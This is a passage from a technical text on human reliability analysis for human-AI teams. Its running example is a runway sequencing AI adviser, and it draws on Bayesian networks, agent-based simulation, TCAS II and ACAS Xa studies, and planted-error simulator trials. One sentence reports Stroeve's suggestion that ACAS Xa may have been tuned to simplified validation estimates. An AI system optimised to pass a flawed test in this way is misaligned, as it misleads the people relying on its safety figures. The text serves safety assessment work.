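*Human Error Dependency Treatment in Human Reliability Analysis* (Cheng and Mosleh, 2025) points out that dependence between human errors often comes from shared organisational or design factors, which existing methods have not explored enough. It proposes representing these factors in a Bayesian network.

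### Shared causes in a Bayesian network

A small network for the runway adviser could include weather, workload and data quality, with arrows running from each cause to its effects. Bad weather makes high workload and poor data more likely. Poor data causes AI errors and makes them harder for the controller to detect, because the controller's display uses the same data. High workload makes the controller more likely to accept wrong advice and to override right advice.

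An analyst then needs a probability for every combination of causes. With invented numbers:

- The weather is bad 10% of the time.
- Workload is high 20% of the time in good weather and 60% in bad weather.
- Data are poor 1% of the time in good weather and 10% in bad weather.
- The AI is wrong 0.5% of the time with good data and 25% with poor data.
- With good data, the controller follows wrong advice with probability 0.2 at normal workload and 0.4 at high workload. With poor data, these rise to 0.6 and 0.8.
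- The controller overrides right advice with probability 0.001 at normal workload and 0.004 at high workload.

In bad weather, the controller follows wrong advice with an average probability of 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.32 when the data are good. The same calculation gives 0.72 when they are poor. Joint errors in bad weather therefore have a probability of

0.9 × 0.005 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.0014 + 0.0180 = 0.0194.

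Wrongful overrides add another 0.0027. Repeating the calculation for other conditions gives:

| Condition | Share of time | AI error | Team error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good weather | 90% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Bad weather | 10% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| All weather | 100% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Poor data, in any weather | 1.9% | 25% | 17% |

The overall result is almost the same as in the four-branch tree, but now the airport can see that team errors are five times as common in bad weather. Poor data occur less than 2% of the time but account for more than half of all team errors. The airport might consider switching the adviser off when a monitor detects poor data. To decide, it would need to know how often controllers make errors with poor data and no AI, because the 5% average is probably too low for those conditions.

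The network can also work backwards from an error to its likely causes. If the controller discovers that one piece of advice was wrong, the probability of poor data rises from 2% to 49%. If the quality of the data doesn't change, the probability that the next piece of advice is also wrong rises from 1% to about 13%. A model with a fixed AI error rate would leave this probability at 1%.

*Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) applies this kind of updating to nuclear operators who have to open a valve by hand after a power failure. They have to first follow a procedure and then operate the right valve. Stress and teamwork affect both tasks, so success at the first suggests that conditions are good for the second. Success at the first task reduces the calculated probability of operating the wrong component by about 2%, from 0.000457 to 0.000447.

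Even this small reduction is too large. To update the probability of poor teamwork after a success, Cheng and colleagues should have divided by the prior probability of that success, which is about 0.987 with their figures, but they divided by 1. The probability of poor teamwork should fall from 0.438 to 0.436, not to 0.430. A failure would be much stronger evidence than a success. According to their table for misunderstood communication, one such failure would raise the probability of high stress from 33% to 79%.

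Because it is more detailed, the runway network needs 13 probabilities, while the four-branch tree needs only three, and experts would have to guess many of them. The network also leaves out any shared cause that the analyst did not think of. A network is most useful when its causes can be measured, as weather and sensor faults usually can, and when the airport could act on the result.

### Does an AI checker multiply reliability?

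*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* gives another example of multiplying human and AI miss rates. If a tired person on a night shift misses 50% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, together they miss 15%. The paper argues that the errors of an AI adviser or auditor are largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention, because software does not get tired or lose concentration. It recognises that correlated errors, such as people deferring to wrong AI output, are the most dangerous kind.

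The argument about tiredness is reasonable. If a tired controller misses a clearly visible vehicle at four in the morning, there is no obvious reason why an AI system should miss it too. But people also make errors because the evidence is poor or misleading, and AI systems can make errors for the same reason.

The endoscopy study shows how much this matters. Multiplying the error rates of the endoscopists and the AI predicts that 6.3% of final decisions would be wrong. But both were wrong in 13.0% of cases, so even someone who always chose correctly when the two disagreed would have been wrong at least that often, unless they also rejected some answers on which the two agreed. The actual error rate was 19.8%, which was still lower than the endoscopists' 23.1% and the AI's 27.1%.

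In four of the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, people's final decisions with AI help were more accurate than their decisions alone but less accurate than the AI's. In these four studies, people overrode the AI's right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones. Adding a person to check an AI therefore does not multiply reliability either.

People can also misjudge how much new information the AI provides. Suppose a controller initially thinks a gap is as likely to be long enough as too short. A radar reading then makes it four times as likely to be long enough as too short, so the controller is 80% sure. An AI system uses the same reading and recommends clearance. If the controller counts this as a second, equally strong piece of evidence, the odds become 16 to 1 and the controller is 94% sure. But the AI has added no information, and the gap is still too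 short in one case in five. A controller who would have waited at 80% might now clear the departure.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake "correlation neglect". In their mathematical model, the effect of AI advice depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, the advice helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse because people count the same evidence twice, although a sufficiently capable AI can outweigh this. With high overlap, the best decisions come from either the person or the AI deciding alone. These results are theoretical, and the model assumes that people do not learn to use the AI better. Still, it shows that even informative advice can do harm, which multiplying reliabilities cannot represent.

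The same problem arises if the airport adds a second AI system to check the first. Suppose this checker misses 10% of the adviser's errors in tests. Multiplying the three error rates gives

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00005,

or one bad clearance in 20,000 short gaps. Now suppose a fifth of the adviser's errors come from a faulty radar feed that the checker also uses, and that it misses all of these. It then misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% of errors, so wrong advice reaches the controller with probability 0.0028. The controller, reassured by the check, follows 60% of it. When the checker blocks wrong advice, the controller decides without AI and makes an error 5% of the time. The total is

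0.0028 × 0.6 + 0.0072 × 0.05 = 0.0020.

This is half the 0.0040 without a checker, before counting wrongful overrides and the checker's false alarms. The checker may well be worth having, but multiplying the probabilities makes it look about 40 times better than it is.

A more capable checker would not necessarily solve this. Amin and colleagues find that if an AI draws on a fixed pool of sources, its overlap with what people know stays roughly the same as it becomes more capable. In the runway example, even a checker that caught all the other errors would miss the one-fifth that came from the faulty radar feed. A less accurate checker that used a camera to measure the aircraft's speed might catch most of those, but the camera would be of little use in fog.

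## Simulating the team over time

The four-branch tree ends when the controller follows or overrides the AI's advice, but at a real airport the aircraft keep moving. The controller may notice a mistake later, the AI may change its recommendation, and either crew may still prevent a collision.

Suppose the runway adviser wrongly recommends letting a departure go ahead of an arrival. As in the earlier timed example, the arrival will reach the runway in 90 seconds, and the departure needs 85 seconds from its takeoff clearance to get clear. The controller gives the clearance after 12 seconds, which is 7 seconds too late. What happens next depends on when the controller discovers the mistake (all timings are invented):

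| Controller notices after | Situation | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | The departure has not yet entered the runway | The departure holds and the arrival lands |
| 40 seconds | The departure is on the runway and the arrival is 50 seconds away | The arrival makes an ordinary go-around |
| 82 seconds | The departure is taking off and the arrival is 8 seconds away | The controller speaks for 4 seconds and the crew react in 3, so the go-around begins 1 second before the runway |

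An event tree with a single branch for corrected errors would group together errors detected early, late and very late, unless the analyst split the branch into three and supplied a probability for each.

Repeated advice is even harder to represent in a tree. If the AI corrects its speed estimate after 50 seconds, it will recommend landing the arriving aircraft first. That would have been the right order at the start, but the departing aircraft is now on the runway. If the controller only tells it to stop, it will be standing in the path of the arriving aircraft.

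An agent-based model can simulate these events second by second. A system-dynamics model is better suited to trust and skill, which change over weeks or months.

### Building a model of the wrong sequence

The analyst starts by listing the agents, what each one knows or is doing, and what determines its next action. For the wrong runway sequence, a small model might contain:

| Agent | State variables | Delays and error rules |
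|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | Estimated speeds and arrival times, recommended sequence | Recalculates every 5 seconds; a speed error may last for several updates |
| Controller | Believed gap, current task, trust in the adviser | Looks at the traffic at irregular intervals; needs time to decide and speak; may skip a check when busy |
| Departing crew | Waiting, lining up, taking off or airborne | Take a few seconds to start moving; may mishear; can stop safely only below a certain speed |
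| Arriving crew | Whether they have seen the departure, and whether they intend to land | Look at the runway at irregular intervals; see less in fog; need time to begin a go-around |
| The two aircraft | Position, height, speed | Accelerate, brake and climb within their physical limits |

The model also needs conditions that affect several agents at once, such as visibility, wind, traffic and the quality of the radar data.

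Each human agent acts on its own picture of the situation, which may be wrong. Blom, Stroeve and de Jong, in *Safety Risk Assessment by Monte Carlo Simulation of Complex Safety Critical Operations*, give the example of a pilot who gets lost on complicated taxiways. The pilot believes the runway is far away and crosses it without noticing the signs. Continuing to taxi makes sense to the pilot, so an analyst who only lists ways the pilot could fail at each assigned task may overlook this scenario.

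The analyst then sets the delays and error rules. A delay is usually a range with some values more likely than others, because a controller may take 3 seconds to respond on one occasion and 12 on another. An error rule might make the controller more likely to skip a check when trust is high and another aircraft is calling. Joint errors arise in the simulation when the AI's estimate is wrong and the controller checks it too late or not at all.

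Next, the analyst connects these decisions to how the aircraft move. In each one-second step, the computer might move both aircraft, update what each agent can see, and then let the agents act. An instruction to go around changes the arriving aircraft's path only after the controller has spoken, the crew have responded and the aircraft has begun to climb.

One run gives one possible outcome. From many Monte Carlo runs, each with new delays, errors and weather, the analyst can find:

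- how often the aircraft come closer than a chosen distance
- how many arrivals make early or late go-arounds
- how long the wrong sequence lasts before someone notices, and who notices it
- how often the AI changes its advice after the controller has acted on it
- which conditions the most dangerous runs have in common.

If 100 runs in a million end in a collision, the estimate is 1 in 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000. If no run ends in a collision, the model's true rate could be as high as 3 in a million. These intervals cover only the randomness of the draws, so they can be narrow even if the rules for the controller are wrong.

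### Splitting rare accidents into stages

Some accidents are too rare to simulate this way. In *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), Stroeve reports that a PC using eight processor cores took 10 minutes to simulate 50,000 encounters between aircraft. At that speed, simulating a billion encounters would take about 139 days, and an accident with a probability of one in a billion would occur in only about one of them.

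The analyst can instead divide the path to the accident into stages that every such accident must pass through. For the runway, with invented numbers:

- The AI gives a wrong sequence for 1 in 1,000 pairs of aircraft.
- The controller clears the departure in 1 in 5 of those cases.
- The arrival gets within 10 seconds of the occupied runway in 1 in 50 of those.
- The aircraft collide in 1 in 200 of those.

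The probability of a collision is then

1/1,000 × 1/5 × 1/50 × 1/200 = 1 in 50 million.

Each of these four probabilities is large enough to estimate with a manageable number of runs. They are multiplied as in an event tree, but the simulation carries much more information from one stage to the next. When a run reaches a new stage, the computer saves its complete state, including the fog, the aircraft's positions and what the controller believes. It then makes several copies and continues each with new random draws. If most runs that get within 10 seconds of the occupied runway are foggy, most of the copies will be foggy too. The final 1 in 200 therefore applies to those conditions rather than to average weather.

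This technique, known as splitting, can be unreliable if very few runs survive a stage. All later copies then come from the same few situations, and the simulation may miss other ways for the accident to happen.

Analysts can also start the simulation when the danger begins. *Strengthening air traffic safety management by moving from outcome-based towards risk-based evaluation* (Stroeve, Som and colleagues, 2016) does this for runway incursions. In one scenario, a small aircraft whose crew is lost enters the runway near its start while a large aircraft is landing in good visibility. The model estimates the probability of a collision once the incursion has begun, so analysts need another source for how often such incursions happen.

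Blom and colleagues estimate some of the probabilities in an event tree from accident and incident databases and from interviews with pilots and controllers. They use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the probabilities that are hard to judge from experience. A risk assessment can therefore use both an event tree and an agent-based model.

### The runway-incursion comparison

In 2013, Stroeve and colleagues compared an agent-based model with an event tree. They built the agent-based model using hybrid Petri nets, which combine diagrams of the states an agent can be in, and the events that change them, with equations for continuous motion. They then simulated it using Monte Carlo methods designed for rare events.

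In *Runway Collision Risk*, an article for aviation staff, Stroeve (2016) reports that the event tree gave a considerably lower collision risk. Stroeve attributes the difference to the tree's limited treatment of how the pilots, the controller and the alerting system depended on one another.

Stroeve also gives results from an agent-based study of runway alerts. In this scenario, a lost crew start to cross a runway without realising it while another aircraft is taking off. The probabilities apply only once this has happened:

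| Who receives automatic alerts | Collision risk in good visibility | Collision risk in reduced visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200 |
| The controller | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 760 |
| The controller and both crews | About 1 in 14,000 | About 1 in 6,200 |

In good visibility, alerting the controller barely changed the risk because the crews usually saw the danger and reacted before the controller could warn them. In reduced visibility, with a visual range of 400 to 1,500 metres along the runway, the same alerts cut the risk by a factor of 3.8. Alerting the crews as well cut it by a factor of 31, since they no longer had to wait for the controller.

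A tree would also have predicted more collisions in poor visibility, and an analyst could reproduce the whole table by adding a separate branch for each combination of alerts and visibility. But the analyst would first need the six probabilities, which here came from simulating who noticed the danger and when. If the analyst assumed that controller alerts always cut the risk by a factor of 3.8, the tree would predict 1 collision in 19,000 in good visibility. The collision risk in the agent-based simulation was almost four times as high.

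An AI system that warns of runway incursions could have the same problem. It might detect nearly every vehicle on the runway and still prevent few collisions, if the vehicles it detects early enough are ones the crew would have seen anyway.

Runway collisions are too rare to show directly which estimate is more accurate. Stroeve and Blom helped develop the agent-based method, so a comparison by independent analysts would be stronger evidence. The alert results also depend on assumptions about how quickly pilots see and respond to other aircraft.

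### TCAS II and ACAS Xa with less predictable pilots

Stroeve's 2023 study compared two collision-avoidance systems. TCAS II, which airliners use now, follows fixed rules. Its intended successor, ACAS Xa, uses large tables of advice that its developers calculated in advance by optimising rewards and penalties. Stroeve likens this to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns to maximise a reward. ACAS Xa is therefore more like an AI adviser than TCAS II is, although the two systems have similar advisories and cockpit displays.

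Developers have usually tested such systems by simulating each encounter once, with pilots who always respond 5 seconds after the first advisory and 2.5 seconds after later ones. They have then added the effects of altimeter errors and unresponsive pilots. Stroeve instead included random sensor errors and varied the pilots' responses within the simulation.

The study used eight sets of 50,000 artificial encounters. Without any advice, the aircraft in four sets would have had a near mid-air collision, defined as passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. In the other four, they would have passed slightly farther apart. The sets also differed in whether the aircraft turned and whether they changed their rate of climb or descent. When random errors were included, Stroeve ran each encounter 20 times, for a million runs per set.

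The hardest encounters included both turns and changes in climb or descent. The table gives the number of near mid-air collisions that remained in every 10,000 encounters that would have led to one without advice:

| How the pilots responded | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Both crews always followed advisories, with standard timing | 39 | 34 |
| Both crews always followed advisories, but their timing and strength of response varied | 46 | 49 |
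| Each crew had a 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory, but could change their minds later | 76 | 95 |
| Each crew had a 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory, and then ignored all later ones | 195 | 211 |
| One crew never responded | 333 | 398 |

A simple tree can reproduce the result for crews who never change their minds. Both crews ignore the advisories in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of encounters, and all of these end in a near mid-air collision. Exactly one crew ignores them in 18% of encounters, and neither does in 81%. With TCAS II, the total is

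0.01 + 0.18 × 0.0333 + 0.81 × 0.0046 = 0.0197,

or 197 in 10,000, compared with 195 in the simulation. For ACAS Xa, the same calculation gives 211, exactly as simulated. The tree still relies on the simulation for the 0.0333 and the 0.0046, but the minimum of 1% needs no simulation at all.

The usual validation formula would have missed that minimum. It averages the results for encounters where both crews respond and those where only one does, but leaves out encounters where neither responds. With a 90% response rate, it gives 69 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters for TCAS II. An ordinary event tree would have corrected this omission without simulating any agents.

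Other results depended on how the pilots and the system interacted. With standard pilots, ACAS Xa did better than TCAS II in these encounters, but it did slightly worse when the pilots' timing varied. A tree with one fixed success rate for each system and another for the pilots would always rank the systems in the same order. The benefit of letting crews change their minds also depended on whether another advisory came in time for them to act on it.

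Small sensor errors sometimes had large effects. Stroeve describes an encounter in which one crew followed TCAS II and the other did not respond. In one run, the responsive crew received TCAS II advisories to level off and then climb, and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart vertically. In another run with the same initial flight paths but different sensor errors, the crew received advisories to keep descending and then to descend faster, and the aircraft passed 53 feet apart. Near mid-air collisions occurred in 13 of the 20 runs of this encounter under TCAS II and in 5 under ACAS Xa.

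This explains why adding altimeter errors after the simulation can be misleading. That method assumes a 50-foot error changes the final separation by about 50 feet, but the error may change the advice. Excluding encounters where both aircraft flew straight, the method underestimated the probability of a near mid-air collision by 5% to 7% for TCAS II and by 9% to 39% for ACAS Xa. Stroeve suggests that developers may have tuned ACAS Xa using such estimates, which would have favoured advice that performs well under the simplified method. The developers of an AI adviser could make a similar mistake by training and testing it only with simulated controllers who always respond on time.

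The systems' advice also caused some near mid-air collisions. Among the hardest encounters that would not have ended in one without the advice, about 3 in every 10,000 did with TCAS II and about 5 in every 10,000 with ACAS Xa.

These figures do not show which system is safer in service. Stroeve used artificial encounters at a single altitude and a development version of ACAS Xa, without the satellite-based position reports it can use. Real aircraft fly straight much more often than they turn and level off at the same time. In a later paper, Stroeve argues that validation, including that of systems that help remote pilots avoid other aircraft, should account for more variation in sensors and human performance.

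### Trust, workload and skill over months

System-dynamics models are designed for gradual changes, such as what happens to a controller's skills over a year with an AI adviser. Simulated encounters do not show these changes, however many are run. The models track quantities such as trust, workload and skill, and use equations to describe how each one affects the others.

Suppose a controller's skill is measured from 0 to 1, and *m* is the share of runway sequences that the controller works out without AI. Practice raises skill and disuse lowers it. With invented rates,

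skill next month = skill + 0.10 × *m* × (1 − skill) − 0.02 × skill.

The skill of a controller who does all the sequencing stays at about 0.83. If the AI takes over 80% of the sequencing, skill falls to 0.81 after two months, 0.70 after a year and eventually 0.50. A two-month trial would detect almost none of this decline. If controllers at Alicante regularly worked without ISA, as proposed, this would raise *m* and slow the loss.

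Feedback can make the decline worse. As skill falls, the controller may find sequencing more tiring and leave more of it to the AI, which further reduces practice. Discovering an AI error could have the opposite effect, by lowering the controller's trust in the AI and prompting them to do more of the work. But less skilled controllers discover fewer errors, so this correction may weaken as the need for it grows.

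The HARMONY project (Human-AI Teaming Research on Multidimensional Modelling for Networked Dynamics) plans to build a system-dynamics model of pilots working with AI at EASA's Level 2. A summary of the project talk *Using System-dynamic Models for investigating Human-AI Teaming in the Flight Deck* describes plans to study how trust, workload, explainability, performance and situational awareness change together. The researchers intend to test the model with trained pilots in realistic flight simulators.

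The talk covers the project's method, initial findings and use cases from accident reports and pilots' views, and a first causal loop diagram centred on trust in AI. Such a diagram shows which factors raise or lower others. It can help researchers find a feedback loop they had overlooked, but it cannot predict how quickly skill will fall or how many more errors a pilot will miss. Those predictions require the simulation and pilot data described in HARMONY's plans.

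### Detail without data

The main objection to these models is that they replace a few uncertain probabilities with many uncertain parameters. The runway model needs values for the controller's checking interval, decision time, trust and workload, and others for both crews, the aircraft and the AI. An analyst can time radio calls and get aircraft speeds from radar, but may have no good data on how trust changes after a wrong recommendation.

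*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) notes that trust, workload and situational awareness are hard to define precisely or measure directly. Different measures of workload often give conflicting results. Wang and Pinto still consider such variables useful in engineering models, but a model that is useful for design can still produce an inaccurate accident rate. With enough unmeasured parameters, an analyst could choose values that make the same AI adviser look either safe or dangerous.

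Supporters of detailed models can reply that sensitivity analysis shows which parameters matter. The analyst changes each one within a plausible range and sees how much the result changes. In the timed runway example, the departure gets clear before the arrival only if the controller gives the clearance within 5 seconds. If the controller's delay is normally distributed with a mean of 6 seconds and a standard deviation of 3 seconds, the clearance comes too late in 63% of cases. Changing the mean by a second either way gives 50% or 75%. But if the arrival is flying at 150 knots instead of 160, the controller has 11 seconds to give the clearance, and it comes too late in only 5% of cases. The airport should therefore measure errors in the AI's speed estimates before spending much effort on the controller's exact reaction time.

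Stroeve's collision-avoidance study supports this reply. In it, pilots' responses usually mattered more than sensor errors, and much more than the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa. Better data on how pilots respond would therefore help researchers most.

A simulation still needs data for its parameters. The most influential parameter in Stroeve's study, the share of first advisories that crews ignore, is also one of the most uncertain. Stroeve assumed 10%, which is close to the estimate of about 11% from a pilot survey, but radar data from around 20 large US airports suggest that pilots did not respond to about 38% of advisories to climb or descend. If two crews decide independently and never change their minds, the chance that neither responds is 1% with the lower figure and 14% with the higher one.

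Sensitivity analysis has other limits. Changing one parameter at a time can miss the effects of combinations, such as a busy controller and a late correction from the AI. And if the simulated controller always looks at the display after an alert, no choice of reaction time will reproduce the distracted controller from the ISA scenarios.

A simpler model would still be uncertain. An event tree that gives the controller a 90% chance of detecting a wrong sequence in time also depends on assumptions about attention, visibility and delay, but combines them in one number. A detailed model lets the airport check some of those assumptions separately, for example by timing controllers in a simulator.

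For the runway adviser, the analyst has good reason to include aircraft motion and response times, because the airport can measure them. Including trust is harder to justify. The analyst could first run the model with low and high trust. If the airport would make the same decision either way, a precise value is unnecessary. Otherwise, before relying on the result, the airport needs evidence from controllers who have received wrong advice.

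## Validating the model before operation

The staged simulation of the wrong runway sequence gave a risk of one collision in 50 million pairs of aircraft. Nobody can check that figure by watching the runway before the AI adviser is in service. The airport can still test the model that produced it, if it asks four questions separately:

| Question | Test | What the test could reveal |
|---|---|---|
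| Is the model built as specified? | Run cases with known answers | The program confuses knots with metres per second |
| Does its structure cover the real failure paths? | Compare it with hazards that other people have listed | The simulated controller can never miss a change on the display |
| Are its inputs right? | Compare them with measurements that played no part in building the model | Controllers take 9 seconds to give a clearance, not 6 |
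| Do its predictions hold? | Write down predictions, then run a new experiment | Controllers follow wrong advice more often than predicted |

### Code, structure and inputs

The analyst can check some of the program's results against earlier calculations. In the timed runway example, the program should report that a clearance after 12 seconds comes 7 seconds too late. If the analyst sets the AI's error rate to zero, joint errors should disappear but wrongful overrides should remain.

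*Agent-Based Modelling of Hazards in ATM* tests the structure by counting how many known hazards in air traffic management a set of models could represent. At first the models represented 58% of the hazards well, 11% partly and 30% not at all. After the researchers added features, mainly related to human performance, these figures were 80%, 7% and 14%. Coverage of hazards involving controllers rose from 42% to 87%. Most of the remaining gaps concerned weather or fell under "other".

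A count like this gives every hazard equal weight, although one missing hazard could matter more than all the rest. If modellers add features to fit a list of hazards, they need a different list for the next test, so the airport should keep some hazards back. Modellers can also test against past accidents. Levine first checked the structure of the nuclear models behind Phoenix against published accounts of events such as the Three Mile Island accident, then tested the models' numbers.

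The model's inputs need their own data. The airport can time clearances and measure errors in the AI's speed estimates, but it needs an experiment to find out how often controllers follow wrong advice from a system they have never used, because ordinary records don't include this. If the analyst uses the results to set the follow rate in the model, the analyst has to test the model's prediction with a different group of controllers.

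### Why accident counts cannot test the prediction

Before the AI enters service, there are no operations with it and so no accidents to count. Even a long trial without an accident would show little about the accident rate. If the true rate per operation is *x*, the chance of *n* independent operations without an accident is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *x* is about 3/*n*, so zero accidents in *n* operations supports an upper bound on the rate of about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

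To support a rate of 1 in 50 million, the airport would need 150 million pairs of aircraft without a collision. At 100,000 pairs a year, that would take 1,500 years.

Simulator trials with real controllers cannot reach such numbers either, but they can test the earlier stages of the accident. A hundred cases of wrong advice would give a fairly good estimate of how often the controller accepts it. With the probabilities in the staged calculation, those hundred cases would produce only 0.4 close approaches on average, so the trial would hardly test that stage and could not test the collision stage at all.

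### A simulator trial with planted errors

In a human-in-the-loop simulation, real controllers work with the adviser while the traffic is simulated. The ISA simulator sessions took this form but included no deliberate wrong advice. A trial for the runway adviser could work like this:

1. **Write down the predictions.** The analyst records the expected follow rate, override rate and detection times, and how large a difference would count against the model.
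2. **Prepare matching situations.** Some controllers get right advice about a gap that is too short, some get wrong advice about the same gap, and others get no advice. The last group shows how many would have made the mistake anyway.
3. **Plant realistic errors.** Out-of-date speeds, underestimated line-up times and advice that the AI should have withdrawn should appear in about the proportions expected in service. If all the planted errors are easy to see from the tower, the follow rate will be too low.
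4. **Keep the timing secret.** Controllers know that the AI can be wrong, as they would in service, but not when it will be.
5. **Let the traffic continue after a mistake.** Stopping the session as soon as the controller gives a bad clearance would hide whether and when the controller corrects it.
6. **Compare the results with the predictions.** The people who classify the recordings should not know what the model predicted.

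The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used similar precautions in a large test of human reliability methods. According to its report *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), the operating crews did not know the scenarios beforehand, and the staff who analysed their performance did not know the predictions. The assessors reviewed the predictions before they saw any crew results.

Detection times matter because a model can get the follow rate right and still underestimate the danger. Suppose a trial includes 92 cases of wrong advice, with these invented results:

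| Controller's response to wrong advice | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects it | 55 | 54 |
| Clears the departure, but corrects the mistake within 40 seconds | 25 | 11 |
| Clears the departure and corrects the mistake later or never | 12 | 27 |

The follow rate is 40% in the prediction and 41% in the trial. But the rate of late or missing corrections is 29% in the trial, more than twice the predicted 13%. The trial result is compatible with a true rate of 21% to 39%, which rules out the predicted rate. When a correction is late or missing, the flight crews may be the only remaining barrier.

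This kind of trial belongs late in development but before live use. On the nine-level human readiness scale that Stroeve and colleagues adopt, level 6 involves demonstrating a mature design in a realistic simulator or the actual environment, and level 7 involves testing it in operation with representative users. An airport could not responsibly plant dangerous errors in live traffic, so it should run the trial at level 6, in a simulator.

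### How many errors the trial needs

The number of cases needed to estimate a follow rate *f* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × f × (1 − f) / e².

Estimating a follow rate of 40% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires 3.84 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.01, or about 92 cases of wrong advice. A margin of 5 points would require about 369. With eight cases, a model that predicted 20% and one that predicted 60% could both pass.

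If the AI is wrong as rarely as in service, most of the trial consists of right advice. At the earlier rate of 30 pieces of advice an hour, 92 errors would require:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Pieces of advice | Simulator hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,200 | 307 |
| 5% | 1,840 | 61 |
| 10% | 920 | 31 |

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but twelve responses from one controller are not, because some people are consistently more trusting than others. A common correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per person and *ρ* measures how similar one person's responses are. If eight controllers each meet 12 errors and *ρ* is 0.2, the 96 cases count as 96/3.2 = 30 independent ones. The margin is then about 18 points instead of 10.

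Wrongful overrides are harder to measure in the smaller trial. If controllers override 0.2% of correct advice, the 9,200-piece trial would produce about 18 overrides, enough for a rough estimate, but the 920-piece trial would produce only one or two. If it produced none, the 3/*n* rule would give only an upper bound of about 0.36%, almost twice the assumed rate. Planting more errors allows a smaller trial to measure over-reliance, but leaves less correct advice for controllers to reject.

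### The cost of planting more errors

Frequent errors can also change the behaviour that the trial is meant to measure. Schuler found that people cross-check more when automation performs worse. Suppose controllers follow 40% of wrong advice in service, where 1% of advice is wrong, but only 25% in a trial where 10% is wrong. A trial with 92 errors would probably give an estimate between 16% and 34%. Adding more controllers would narrow the range around 25% without bringing it closer to 40%.

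Several designs can limit this effect:

- **One error per controller.** In a two-hour session with 60 pieces of advice, one error makes an error rate of 1.7%. If it comes in the second hour, the controller has already had a long run of good advice. The airport would need 92 controllers and 184 simulator hours, but the cases would be close to independent.
- **Separate analysis of first errors.** If controllers follow 40% of the first planted errors and 20% of later ones, the first figure is the better estimate for a controller who has not recently seen the AI fail. The second can test how the model changes trust after an error.
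- **Different error rates for different groups.** Groups that meet 2%, 5% and 10% wrong advice would show how quickly the follow rate changes. The analyst would still have to extend the trend to rarer errors.
- **Errors spread over routine training.** One planted error every few months would be closer to real use, although the results would take much longer to collect.

None of these designs removes the effect of being in a simulator. Controllers may check more carefully because somebody is watching, or less carefully because no lives are at stake. The airport should therefore allow for controllers checking either more or less carefully in operation than they did in the simulator.

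### What two benchmark studies found

Most airports will have to estimate some human error probabilities without running their own trial. Two large nuclear studies tested how accurate such estimates are. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* reports that these studies compared methods with the performance of real crews, whereas earlier benchmarks had mostly compared methods with one another. Comparing methods only with one another can miss errors they all share.

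In the international study, 14 crews worked in a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at defined tasks in easy and complex versions of two emergencies. In one complex version, a steam-line break and failed radiation indicators made it hard to recognise a leak in a steam generator. Seven of the 14 crews did not identify and isolate the leaking generator as required.

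The predictions disagreed widely. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, a paper on both studies, reports that the estimates for a single task in the leak scenarios differed by a factor of about 30 to 100, even excluding the highest and lowest. For the other emergency, a loss of water supply to the steam generators, the factor was about 10. No method's estimates were consistently high or low, and the NRC warns against assuming that any particular method is cautious enough to serve as a screening tool.

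Many teams underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest tasks. In the complex version of the water emergency, crews had to begin emergency cooling when the water level in two of the three generators fell below 12%. Two level indicators were stuck just above 12% while the real level fell to zero. Nearly all the teams predicted a failure probability above 1 in 10, but many estimates were too low. Some crews were so focused on the procedure for restoring water that they did not analyse the levels.

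For human-AI teams, this is the most worrying result in either study. The false indicators resembled wrong AI advice because they came from a source the crews normally used and gave no warning that they were wrong. The same methods may do no better with a misleading AI adviser.

However, the teams were too pessimistic about recovery. Every crew that missed the first deadline for starting emergency cooling still started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most teams had used dependence formulas based on THERP. The NRC concluded that analysts need to consider how new information and changing conditions can help a crew recover. Similarly, a controller who accepts wrong advice may notice the mistake once the arriving aircraft comes into view.

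The US study tested whether analysts who used the same method would agree. Nine teams used four methods, with at least two teams per method, to predict the performance of four crews at a US plant. These teams could visit the plant and interview its trainers. For most tasks, their estimates differed by a factor of about 10 to 30, which was less than in the international study. But for the easiest task they differed by a factor of about 1,000, mainly because of two outliers.

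The NRC also found that teams sometimes reached similar probabilities while disagreeing about what would cause the failure. Analysts differed over which performance-shaping factor should represent a problem, how strongly to rate it and how much credit to give for recovery. For the runway adviser, two analysts could agree on a 40% follow rate but recommend different improvements because one attributed it to the display and the other to trust.

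Both studies had few crews. When no crew failed at a task, the data ruled out only error probabilities above roughly 1 in 10, leaving a plausible range of about three orders of magnitude. The studies could therefore show that error estimates for hard tasks were too low, but could not confirm low estimates for easy ones. The researchers learned more from watching how crews struggled, including those that eventually succeeded. Those running a planted-error trial should likewise record near misses and ask controllers why they noticed or missed the wrong advice.

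### Assessing bias and uncertainty

Once the analyst knows where the model may be wrong, they estimate how much this could change the result. *Structured assessment of bias and uncertainty in Monte Carlo simulated accident risk* (Everdij, Blom and Stroeve, 2006) describes a method that starts by listing every known difference between the model and reality. Some differences concern parameter values, while others concern the model's structure, the hazards it leaves out, the numerical shortcuts or the operation itself.

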